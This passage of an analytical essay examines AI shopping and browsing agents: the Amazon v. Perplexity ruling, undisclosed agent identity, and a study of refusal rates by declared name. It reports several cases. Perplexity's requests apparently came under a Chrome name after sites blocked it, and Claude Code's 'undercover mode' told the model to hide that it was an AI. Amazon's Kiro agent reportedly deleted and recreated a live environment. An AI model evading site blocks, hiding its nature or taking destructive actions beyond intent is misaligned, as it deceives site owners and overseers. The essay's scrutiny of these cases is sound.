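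That leaves Perplexity and the user. As a company, Perplexity can be a "whoever," so the court had to decide whether it was using the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers. Smith relies on the Supreme Court's statement that access means entering a computer system or a part of it. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots from the user's machine and sent instructions back, and the panel held that doing this does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's system. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

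Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to do next, whereas Perplexity itself had said that the Assistant "behaves like an efficient human shopper." Amazon argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions were those of the company whose servers directed it.

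Amazon's argument has some force, because the absence of a direct connection can't settle every case. A burglar who takes remote control of an employee's laptop and uses it to open the employer's files has surely accessed those files, even if every request comes from the laptop. Comet's user, unlike the employee, asked for the task, but a user who asks for a cheap lamp hasn't chosen the individual pages the Assistant opens, and Perplexity's servers help choose them. Smith leaves room for this objection by not deciding whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to gain entry itself.

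### Two earlier cases about acting through users

Amazon relied heavily on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a site that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. In a promotional campaign, it rewarded users for inviting friends and caused messages to go out to those friends within Facebook. Facebook told Power Ventures to stop, but it continued. The court held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA, even though its users had agreed to share the promotion.

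The case clearly resembles Comet's, since both companies acted through willing users and continued after the site objected. Smith distinguishes the earlier case because the court assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. The court focused almost entirely on authorization, so it did not settle what access means.

This is a fair account of the earlier decision, but it distinguishes the two cases narrowly. Smith acknowledges that the description in *Power Ventures* implied that the company had entered Facebook's servers. The opinion doesn't explain in detail what Power Ventures did that Perplexity doesn't do. If a later court finds that an agent's operator did access a site, it could still apply *Power Ventures* to decide whether a user's permission is enough once the site has withdrawn its own.

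Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, didn't fit either. BrandTotal's browser extension copied data that Facebook had already sent to its users during ordinary browsing, and a district court held in 2022 that this was not access to Facebook's computers. Smith observes that the Assistant appears to do more than collect data passively. It opens pages and takes steps on the site, which is why Amazon said *BrandTotal* was a different case.

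Because there is no close precedent, Smith gives weight to the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and Smith doubts that Congress meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with Comet. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a court brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union raised a related concern, that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools in the public interest.

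The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. A shopper who chooses to use the Assistant may get a worse delivery option, but it isn't clear that the shopper would blame Amazon. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert could not fully replicate the reported security risks, and only one of the risks in that expert's declaration involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon's. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California's law also covers a person who causes a computer to be accessed, but Smith again concluded that the relevant person is the user.

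### What the decision leaves open

In a preliminary ruling, the panel held that Amazon was unlikely to prove its claim on the existing record and sent the case back to the district court. It did not decide whether Amazon's refusal would have made access unauthorized, whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other areas of law, or whether Perplexity had deliberately disguised the agent. Smith limits the holding to the meaning of "access" in the two statutes and to the technology described in the parties' filings.

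Many newer agents work differently from Comet, which sends its requests from a computer the user owns. Muse runs on a virtual machine in the cloud, so there may be no browser on the user's own computer between the operator's system and the shop. Meta could argue that its users are the ones acting, as people do when they rent a remote desktop and browse from it. But it couldn't simply rely on the finding that the operator's servers never contact Amazon's. The decision is therefore more reassuring for makers of local browser agents than for operators of cloud agents such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots.

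Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the decision, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless," according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10, leaving the August ruling in place.

Smith had noted in a footnote that the decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted. The panel took its account of the system from the parties and from a brief by EFF and others, so a material error in that account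 could reopen the question of who accessed Amazon.

### Amazon's terms and the block on Muse

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20, as *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported. People who sent the agent to Amazon's store saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, which Amazon's customers had agreed to. Before the block, Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

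Amazon's objections to Muse largely repeat its case against Comet. According to Constantin, Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse appears to capture and save customers' credentials. Amazon also says that Muse scrapes account data, and that agents bypass the personalized parts of its pages, so customers see products unrelated to their shopping history.

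Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that the agent can use credentials from secure storage without seeing them. This addresses the worry that the model could read or leak a password, but not Amazon's complaint that an undeclared third party can act inside the account, since an agent can do that without seeing the password. Meta did not respond to several news organizations' requests for comment on the block.

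An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison suits "Buy with Pro" better than it suits Comet or Muse, because a delivery company places many orders under its own name and has its own dealings with the restaurant. A personal agent is more like an assistant who phones in the boss's usual order, and few restaurants would insist on knowing whether the boss or the assistant is calling. But Meta supplies the same agent to millions of people, so its choices can affect a shop's business in ways that the choices of an assistant with one boss can't.

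Some of the contract terms are older than shopping agents. Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* quotes clauses in Amazon's Conditions of Use that prohibit "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" and the use of account information for a third party's benefit. It is debatable whether an agent that buys a lamp for an account holder breaks either clause, because it gathers data to shop but mainly benefits the account holder. Kaba also refers to Agent Terms within the Conditions of Use, which Amazon says require agents to act transparently. A clear duty to identify the agent would give Amazon a simpler claim than the general ban on robots.

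Contract law also changes who may be liable. Amazon sent Muse's users a message reminding them that they had accepted its terms. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user is also the most obvious person to have broken the terms on access. Amazon could close that customer's account, though it would lose the customer's business. To win against an operator, Amazon needs a further argument, such as that the operator accepted the terms itself or wrongly induced customers to break them. The ruling that protected Comet's users from the risk of criminal liability therefore leaves them subject to Amazon's terms, which they may never have read.

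Amazon will probably block agents from companies besides Meta. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

### Agents with an employee's permissions

The same confusion arises inside companies, where one company may own the site and employ the user. A company gives an engineer permission to change a live system because it has hired that person, trained them and can hold them responsible. If the engineer starts a coding agent in a session that is already logged in, the agent gets the same permissions. Because the company allows the engineer to delete the system and the software checks only the engineer's account, the agent can delete it too, without anyone having decided that an AI should be able to.

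Companies often give people broad permissions and rely on their judgment, rather than written rules, to prevent harm. An engineer may go years without considering deleting a production database, even though their permissions allow it. An agent with the same permissions, looking for the quickest way to fix a fault, may treat deletion as one option among several, particularly if its instructions don't rule it out.

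In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, had suffered a 13-hour interruption the previous December after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. The agent had reportedly decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed the emphasis on AI and said the interruption affected a single service in one region of mainland China. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Amazon said the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or through manual action.

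Amazon may well be right about the cause. Tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion whether a person or an agent had attempted it, so the remedy is largely conduct-based. But the agent used a person's permissions to take a step that the person might not have taken. Calling this user error settles who should have set the limits, but it doesn't show that an engineer working alone would have made the same choice.

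Amazon's position on Kiro is also in some tension with its case against Perplexity. In its own workplace, Amazon described the agent as a tool and said the person whose permissions it used was responsible. In court, it argued that the Assistant's autonomous actions belonged to the company directing it, even though a customer had started the task. Amazon can partly reconcile these positions because it owned the system that Kiro changed and could set the engineer's permissions, whereas it had told Perplexity to stay out. Even so, whether an agent "is just a tool" seems to depend partly on who is likely to be blamed.

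The distinction between delegation and impersonation matters when a company requires two people to approve a change. Suppose one engineer's agent writes a change, and a colleague's agent approves it using that colleague's login. With impersonation, the log shows two employees, and the rule appears to have worked. But no person may have read the change, and if both agents run on the same model, they may have overlooked the same mistake. With delegation, the log would name an agent at each step, so the company could require at least one approval from a person acting directly.

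The delegation log shows which identity requested an action, but not whether the engineer understood it, and an engineer can approve a change without reading it. The log still helps an investigator start from the right question. After an outage, asking why Priya deleted something leads to a different repair than asking why Priya's agent had permission to delete it.

### Whether presenting as the user is false

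If the Ninth Circuit is right that the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Perplexity could argue that an agent does not lie by appearing as the user. It could say that a log naming Ana is correct because the account is hers, she asked for the purchase, and the law treats her as the person making it.

This defense works for some of what the agent communicates. A valid session token indicates that the request comes through Ana's account, which is true if Ana has authorized the agent. The agent can also truthfully submit her address or delivery choice. People routinely have others fill in forms for them, and the information doesn't become false because someone else typed it.

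But legal attribution determines who is responsible for an act, not how it happened. A company is bound by a contract its lawyer signs on its behalf, but a lawyer who says the chief executive read the contract, knowing she didn't, is still lying. Similarly, Ana may be the legal actor in a purchase she never saw. If the shop asks whether a person is operating the browser and the agent indicates that one is, that answer is false, whatever the CFAA means by "access." Smith's opinion doesn't justify the answer, because the court wasn't deciding what counts as honest.

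The User-Agent string is harder to judge. Comet is a browser that works much like Chrome, and browsers have long included other products' names in their strings for compatibility. A string containing "Chrome" is therefore weak evidence of deceit by itself, because the name may be there only so that sites send pages Chrome can display. An ordinary browser's string also describes the browser and doesn't indicate whether its user is human.

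Before Amazon objected, Comet's generic string might have been only a compatibility label. Once Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify the agent and had built a barrier against it, Perplexity knew that Amazon would take a string that didn't name an agent to mean that no agent was present. If Perplexity then changed the software so that Amazon would keep believing this, as Amazon alleges and Perplexity disputes, it was using the string to deceive Amazon, regardless of who legally accessed the store.

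An agent that doesn't identify itself when nobody has asked has made no false statement, though it may know that the site will draw the wrong conclusion. A site's terms can make that silence a breach of contract, and in some settings the law may also require AI to be disclosed. But breaching a duty to disclose isn't automatically lying, and a user who objects to the duty may think that a shop has no more right to know about the agent than about a friend giving advice over the phone.

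Delegation avoids much of this argument. The description "Shopping-agent.example, acting for Ana" is accurate whether a court later decides that Ana, the agent's operator or both of them accessed the shop. Delegation is also compatible with Perplexity's claim that the agent should have Ana's permissions, since a delegation token can carry every right that an impersonation token could. The operator does give up the ability to keep using those rights once the shop refuses its agent. Credentials that link an agent to its user can let the shop verify the description, but the shop can still refuse the agent.

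## What counts as misreporting

Misreporting means causing the other side to believe something false about whether a human or an AI is acting, or about which agent it is. A web server has no beliefs, so when only software reads the signal, the relevant beliefs are those the site's owners would form from their logs or held when they set up their filter. Not every misreport is wrong, because the other side is not always entitled to the truth. For example, a researcher checking whether a travel site quotes some customers higher prices may have to pose as an ordinary customer, and the site's owners have a weak claim to be told.

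### From false statements to silence

The clearest case is an outright claim to be human. Suppose a voice agent calls a restaurant, and the employee who answers asks whether she is speaking to a person. If the agent says yes, it deceives her, and her question shows that this matters to her. She is entitled to a true answer, or at least to an open refusal to answer. A joke is less clear. In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) asked Siri whether it was a computer, and it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" this. Siri would have fooled few people in 2015, as Walsh acknowledges, but the same joke from a more fluent voice might fool many. A chatbot's claim to be human does not deceive a user who has asked it to play a human character.

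A false answer on a form is nearly as clear a case, once we know whom the question is about. Ana's agent can truthfully fill in her name and address. But a box that says "I am not a robot" asks who is operating the browser now, so an agent that ticks it misleads the shop, even though Ana is human. The shop has a slightly weaker claim to the truth than the restaurant employee, because sites often show such boxes to everyone without having decided to exclude agents. Still, the shop did ask, and the agent could have handed the form back to Ana. When a form asks "Are you the account holder?" and allows only yes or no, an agent acting for the account holder can't describe its position accurately.

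Context matters more with a counterfeit technical signal, such as a browser's name sent by an agent. The agent may send that name only for compatibility. But if an agent gives its own name, is refused, and returns a second later under a browser's name, the site's owners will conclude that the agent has left and a person has arrived. The second name is false even if the refusal was unfair and the agent had a right to enter.

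Silence can also mislead when the other side expects a declaration. The dispute over Comet's missing declaration is partly about this. If a software project asks contributors to label code written by AI, its maintainers will assume that a person wrote any unlabeled code. The rule entitles them to assume this, so their claim is strongest against a contributor who accepted the rule or at least knew about it. Likewise, a site has a weaker claim against an operator when it relies on terms the operator never agreed to than when it has asked the operator directly.

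The most disputed case is an agent that doesn't identify itself when nobody has asked. For example, an agent might read a public page under a generic name, on a site with no rule about agents. This is probably not misreporting. The owner may later look at the log and assume that the visitor was a person, but the agent did little to cause that belief, and the owner hadn't made anything depend on it. Cloudflare would disagree, at least about crawlers, because it holds that well-intentioned ones always identify themselves. If enough operators did this, sites could reasonably start to assume that a visitor that didn't identify itself as a crawler wasn't one.

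### Operator, user or model

A misreport can come from the operator's design, the user's instructions, or a choice the model made without instruction. Who is responsible depends on the source, which the site usually can't see. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates the first two.

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of the tool's source code, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. The code included an "undercover mode" for work on public software projects. A posted copy, *source dump of claude code*, shows that the mode worked only in versions built for Anthropic's staff. It switched on automatically unless the software recognized an internal project, and staff could not force it off. Its stated purpose was to keep the names of unreleased models from leaking, but it also told the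 model to leave out "any mention that you are an AI," omit any credit line, and describe its changes as a human developer would.

Alex Kim, an independent developer who analyzed the leak, thought hiding codenames was reasonable but wrote that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing." Scientific American asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply. The sample descriptions in the file, such as one about fixing a bug, contain nothing false. They misreport only by omitting the AI's involvement, and only where a project's maintainers expected to be told about it. But Anthropic chose in advance to omit this from every public project its staff might work on, including any that required a label. The responsibility is therefore mostly Anthropic's, even if an individual engineer submitted the code.

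The public version of Claude Code credits itself in commit messages by default, but users can turn this off. *Keep Claude Code out of your commit messages for good* (Clermont, 2026) explains how, and gives as a reason that a developer who reviews all the code and takes full responsibility for it may not want to share the credit with a tool. That is reasonable where nobody has asked for a label. If a project requires one, the user who removes it is mainly at fault, since Anthropic's default would have disclosed the AI's part.

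Clermont adds that many developers first try instructing the model to leave out the credit line, but that a few hours into a session the model adds it anyway. An operator that only instructs its agent to disclose that it is an AI should expect similar lapses.

Some models claim to be human when neither the operator nor the user has asked them to. A model can't pay a fine or lose its account, so responsibility has to fall on whoever could have prevented the claim. That is usually the operator, which chose the model and can test it before release. A user may not know what the agent told a shop. If an operator learns of the behavior and doesn't fix it, the operator has in effect made it part of the design.

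### Perplexity's undeclared requests

In August 2025, Cloudflare and Perplexity disputed what Perplexity's software did after websites refused it access. According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), customers complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had disallowed it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared names, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Cloudflare then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all automated visitors in robots.txt, and added rules that blocked Perplexity's named crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about these sites, the answers described their contents in detail.

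Cloudflare says that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came instead from addresses outside Perplexity's published range, labeled as Chrome on a Mac. It put this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. Cloudflare took Perplexity off its list of verified bots. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, the fetcher stopped after reading robots.txt, and stopped again when Cloudflare removed that restriction but showed a block page.

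Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) replies that its assistant is not a crawler, because it fetches a page only when a person has just asked a question, and it doesn't store the page or train on it. Perplexity says Google also puts users' requests ahead of robots.txt when it fetches pages for them. It says Cloudflare wrongly attributed the disguised traffic to Perplexity by mistaking unrelated requests from BrowserBase for Perplexity's own. BrowserBase is a third-party cloud browser service that Perplexity says it used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Perplexity also accuses Cloudflare of hiding its methods and suggests that it might have wanted publicity.

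If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, at least 98 percent of the undeclared traffic that Cloudflare counted had nothing to do with Perplexity. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Cloudflare says only that it identified the traffic with machine learning and network signals. But that mistake would not explain Perplexity's answers about the test sites. Hardly anyone knew the sites existed, so the details in those answers almost certainly came from requests made on Perplexity's behalf, whoever owned the machines. An operator that uses a supplier to fetch pages its own crawler can't reach also bears some responsibility for how the supplier identifies itself.

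Perplexity's other argument is mainly about access. According to Fast Company Middle East, the company did not deny bypassing robots.txt but argued that a site willing to show a page to a person should also show it to that person's bot. Even if this is correct, it is no reason to use Chrome's name. Perplexity could have claimed a right of access under Perplexity-User, the name it already had for requests prompted by users. The test is therefore good evidence that someone fetched pages for Perplexity under a false name after being refused access, though it doesn't show how often this happened. Cloudflare sells bot management, and its post assured customers that its products already stopped the undeclared crawler.

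### One request to Grok

DataDome, another company that sells bot protection, published a smaller test in December 2025. According to PPC Land, its researcher Jérôme Segura asked xAI's chatbot Grok to fetch one page on a website that DataDome had set up for the test. DataDome's *The Great Masquerade* (2025) reports that the server logged 16 requests from 12 addresses, and that none of the requests named Grok or xAI. Some were labeled as Chrome on a Mac or Safari on an iPhone, and several addresses belonged to home internet providers. Seven requests that arrived within one second carried the default name of a programming library.

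DataDome says the traffic "masqueraded as standard human users," but this can be true of at most nine of the requests. The other seven gave a library's default name, from which the site could tell that a script was visiting but not whose it was, so they were anonymous rather than disguised. The browser names are harder to defend, because compatibility might explain one of them but is a poor explanation for three versions of Chrome and an iPhone in response to a single prompt.

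The evidence is thinner than in Perplexity's case. The log covers one prompt, DataDome doesn't say that the site had refused Grok, and its article includes no response from xAI. DataDome suggests that Grok sends many requests so that some will get through if others are blocked. That is plausible, but a server log can't show motive. The requests in the log didn't name Grok, so a site owner could not have used its name to admit or refuse them.

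### Borrowed names and people posing as AIs

Misreporting also includes falsely claiming to be a well-known AI agent. Many sites admit these agents by name, so a scraper can sometimes get in by using one of their names. *Spoofed AI agents flood websites, straining defences* (Mitchell, 2026) reports figures from DataDome for January and February 2026. DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, Meta-externalagent, and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to be ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4 percent of requests using its name. DataDome sells a remedy for such impersonation, and these counts are small compared with the 7.9 billion agent requests it recorded in those two months.

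A scraper that uses the name of another operator's agent deceives the site about which agent is visiting, and the scraper may contain no AI at all. The site is entitled to the truth because it granted access based on the name. The deception also harms the operator, since the site may blame the operator for the scraping and block its real agent.

On Moltbook, where only AI agents were supposed to post, people posed as AIs. Agents had to pass a CAPTCHA before posting, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that people could also pass it and post through agent accounts at scale. It documents spam campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a 404 Media investigation, which found that a security flaw let people post as any agent on the site.

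Li tried to estimate how many Moltbook accounts were acting on their own. Agents there typically woke at set intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should have posted fairly regularly. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a low result means regular posting. About 15 percent of accounts scored below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy, and 55 percent scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence. The rest were ambiguous. Li also examined six viral episodes, including an apparent AI religion and posts about consciousness, and traced none of them to a clearly autonomous account.

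Timing is indirect evidence, though. An agent may post irregularly for technical reasons, and Li found no significant link between an account's timing and either the content of its posts or its owner's profile. The timing evidence gets some support from what happened after a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook, when 88 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular patterns, compared with 37 percent overall. But owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so the accounts that returned early may just be those whose owners were paying attention.

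"Human influence" also covers two different things. If a person types a post and publishes it through an agent's account, readers are wrong about who is speaking. But when a person tells an agent to write about founding a religion, an AI did write the post, and the account is what it claims to be. Readers may still wrongly conclude that the agent thought of the idea itself. They had some claim to know that a person suggested it, since Moltbook presented itself as a place to watch AIs, but their mistake is about the agent's independence rather than whether it is an AI.

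### Duties to disclose

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed duties to disclose AI, mostly because people might mistake an AI for a person. Walsh proposed a "Turing Red Flag law" that would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and require the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. The name recalls a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of motor vehicles with a red flag. Walsh concedes that the old law restricted vehicles more than safety required, which benefited the railways. Critics of Amazon's disclosure demands similarly worry that the demands could benefit established companies.

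Walsh's proposal is broader than the laws that followed, because it deliberately covers interactions between AIs. Walsh argues that if you send a bot to negotiate the price of a car, you want it to know whether it is dealing with a person or the dealer's bot. Walsh also discusses online poker, where sites already banned bots and most players would probably want to know if an opponent was one. But the proposal concerns interactions with "another agent," and a server that only returns web pages is hardly an agent.

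California's bot law is much narrower. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* forbids using a bot to mislead a person in California online about its artificial identity, but only if the user intends to mislead and does so to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Clearly disclosing the bot is a complete defense. "Person" includes companies and other legal entities, as an analysis by the California Assembly notes, so a shop could in principle be the one deceived. But an agent that hides its nature while placing a genuine order hasn't obviously deceived the shop about the order. The law also depends on someone's intent, so it is a poor fit for a model that claims to be human without being told to. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410*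 (2025).

The European Union's AI Act places the duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name. Under Article 50(1), they must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that amendments postponing other parts of the Act left this duty unchanged. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A separate duty to mark AI-generated content had a grace period for existing systems that ended on December 2.

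The Act doesn't use the word "agent," as Conventus Law observed when the Commission published draft guidance. The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), is not binding, but it says that agents should disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for. If a provider can't predict whether its agent will deal with people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to do so. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. An agent that phones a restaurant and claims to be human therefore points to a failure by its provider, even if nobody told it to lie.

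Most web browsing falls outside this duty, because the Commission excludes systems that operate only through machine-to-machine communication or without direct contact with people. An agent that writes to a seller through a shop's website may have to identify itself, because a person could read the message and reply, but an agent that loads the shop's product pages generally doesn't. The guidelines also say that machine-readable marks are not enough on their own, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure. A web server, however, needs a signal that software can read. An agent could remind its user at each key step that it is an AI, as the guidelines recommend, and still identify itself to the shop's server as a browser. To find out whether a visitor is an agent, the shop has to rely on its own terms and whatever it can detect.

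## When misreporting pays

Whether an operator gains by hiding its agent depends on how much access an honest declaration costs, how often someone detects the disguise, and what happens then. A small model combines these. Suppose that getting into a site is worth V to the operator. The site admits the agent with probability a_D if it declares itself and with probability a_H if it claims to be human. If the agent claims to be human, someone catches it with probability q, and the operator then loses L. On average, declaring is worth V × a_D and posing as human is worth V × a_H − qL. Misreporting pays when posing is worth more, which is when

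V(a_H − a_D) > qL.

V is the value of a successful visit, such as the commission on a sale. The difference a_H − a_D is the share of visits that the agent loses by being honest. If a site treats agents and people alike, this difference is zero and the agent gains nothing by lying, however valuable the visit. The probability q excludes visits on which a filter recognizes the disguise and refuses the page, because a_H already accounts for those. L is the operator's loss beyond that one visit, for example from a lawsuit or from removal from a list of trusted bots. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list in 2025.

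V and L can fall on different people. If a shop closes the account of a customer who used an undeclared agent, the customer bears the loss, while the operator that disguised the agent may keep the customer's subscription fee. That operator will hide its agent more readily than it would if it bore the loss itself.

An operator that sends many disguised requests will probably get caught eventually, but this doesn't necessarily deter it. Suppose each request has a one-in-a-million chance of being detected. An operator that sends three million a day, the low end of Cloudflare's disputed estimate for Perplexity, has about a 95 percent chance of getting caught each day. But it also gains from three million visits, so the disguise is unprofitable only if the loss from each detection exceeds a million times the average gain from a visit.

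The model leaves out conscience and legal duty, which lead some operators to declare their agents even when misreporting would benefit them more. It also treats the probabilities as fixed, although sites will change their filters if many agents lie.

### The price of a declared name

In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how much access a client loses because of the name it declares. In October 2026, they requested pages from the 10,000 most popular domains on a standard ranking, first as the Chrome browser and then under 14 other names. They changed only the User-Agent string and kept the network address, encryption settings and other browser headers the same.

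A site may fail to answer for reasons unrelated to the name, so each batch of requests, which took a minute or two, included three visits as Chrome, one at the start, one at the end, and one at a random point in between. Chen and colleagues counted a refusal only if the site served Chrome all three times. The randomly timed visit also acted as a placebo, and it failed on 0.2 percent of sites when the other two succeeded. The researchers tried the homepage and up to two other pages, and counted a site as refusing a name if it did so on any of them.

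Of the 10,000 domains, 6,648 returned a web page to Chrome. After merging domains that belonged together, such as the country versions of one search engine, the researchers had usable results for 4,705 sites. The table gives the percentage of sites that refused each name. The columns for the home connection and the data center cover only homepages from a subsample.

| Declared name | Campus network | Home connection | Data center |
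|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox (a browser) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unknown bot | 5.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude-User | 17.7 | 13.4 | 6.6 |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3 | 15.2 | 11.3 |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| GPTBot | 26.2 | 21.0 | 16.4 |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8 | 22.7 | 13.9 |
| Googlebot (Google's search crawler) | 21.6 | 16.3 | 12.1 |

Sites refused AI names 17.7 to 27.8 percent of the time when visited from the campus network. The Firefox result shows that sites were not reacting to just any change in the string. The unknown bot, whose name identified it as a bot but belonged to no known company, was refused about a quarter as often as a typical AI name, so most refusals of AI agents depend on the particular name. When the researchers returned four or five days later, 98.6 percent of the refusals of AI names recurred.

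Some sites refuse a client whatever it calls itself. In a subsample of 1,028 sites that served a full Chrome browser, 10.4 percent refused a simpler client that called itself Chrome but didn't run the pages' scripts. To separate the effect of the name from the effect of the software, Chen and colleagues calculated the "spoofing dividend", the share of refusals that disappear when the same client claims to be an ordinary browser instead of declaring itself an agent. For the simpler client, it was 61 percent from the campus network and 69 percent from the home connection.

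An operator could not have predicted most of these refusals from the sites' published rules. In 88 percent of the cases where a site refused an on-demand fetcher, its robots.txt did not forbid that fetcher. Of the sites that did forbid a fetcher, 62 percent served it anyway. An operator that obeys robots.txt can therefore lose access without breaking any published rule.

Much of the mismatch comes from intermediaries. Cloudflare and Akamai stood in front of 49 percent of the sites but accounted for 75 percent of the refusals, and they seemed to follow different rules. Sites behind Akamai refused the unknown bot 32 percent of the time and ChatGPT-User 45 percent of the time, which suggests a general suspicion of bots. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown bot 0.9 percent of the time and ChatGPT-User 27 percent of the time, which points to a rule about AI names. About half of the sites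 that refused any AI name refused all eight in the test. Many owners may therefore have made a single choice about AI, or accepted a default, without considering each agent.

Declared agents also sometimes get a different page. Depending on the AI name, 3.2 to 4.6 percent of sites altered their content, but 2.9 percent also did so for the unknown bot, so little of this is specific to AI. The clearest exception was a major news publisher that included a bank's sponsored text in the page it served to every AI name, but not in the page it served to browsers and Googlebot. In such cases, an honest agent gets in, but the visit is worth less than V.

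Losing a page can matter to the user. Chen and colleagues had six language models answer questions about 38 refused pages, using only what the site had returned to the declared agent. For nearly all of these pages, the answers differed materially from those based on the copy a browser received. A real agent could often look elsewhere, so its user would usually lose less than this suggests.

### Whose honesty is expensive

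The client in this experiment was the researchers' own program using OpenAI's and Anthropic's names, so many sites may have refused it as an impostor. The Googlebot result supports this, because sites refused a false claim to be Googlebot about as often as they refused an AI name. Since few popular sites want to disappear from Google's search results, the sites presumably admit the real Googlebot and refuse imitations.

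Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's own fetcher to request 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of it. Sites can verify the genuine fetcher because Anthropic publishes the addresses it sends requests from. It retrieved 77 percent of the pages and declined to fetch another 14 percent because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. Sites blocked it from only 2 percent. If these figures apply to the 17.7 percent of sites that refused the imitation, a verified fetcher would miss about 4 percent of popular sites, mostly because it obeys opt-outs. Anthropic therefore has little to gain by disguising this fetcher.

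Chen and colleagues conclude that declaring puts companies with published addresses at little disadvantage and everyone else at a large one, including agents built on open-source tools. The claim about everyone else seems too strong. An honest agent from a small company would use its own unfamiliar name, not ChatGPT-User. The closest match in the study is the unknown bot, which 5.7 percent of sites refused. That low refusal rate may not last, since sites can block the new name once they learn that it belongs to an AI agent.

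The experiment better fits an agent that has a well-known name but can't prove it. Agents that run in the user's own browser, such as Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, are in this position. Their requests come from the user's home IP address, which the operator can't put on a public list. If such an agent honestly gave its operator's name, it would look like an imitation to many sites.

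Proof of identity also helps only when the site is worried about impostors. Amazon objects to Muse itself, so a verified name would make Muse easier to block. For an agent that a site has specifically excluded, a_D is zero even if the agent can prove its name, so its incentive to hide is as strong as possible.

On less popular sites, an on-demand fetcher loses less access by identifying itself honestly. In a sample of 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and 1 million, 7.8 to 10.9 percent refused such fetchers by name, while 19.7 to 22.1 percent refused crawlers that collect training data. Agents that answer users' questions therefore face refusals mainly on popular sites, while training crawlers face them on sites of almost any popularity.

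These figures come from reading public pages during one week. The researchers did not log in, buy anything or use the sites' search pages, so they could not measure refusals inside customer accounts, which concern Amazon and the banks most. They tested only one company's verified fetcher. Two of their three networks were in the same country, and refusal rates were lower from the third, in Australia, although the ranking of the names barely changed. The method also excludes any site that refused Chrome. Sites left out of a second round for lack of valid results had refused AI names unusually often in the first, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

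### How large a loss would deter

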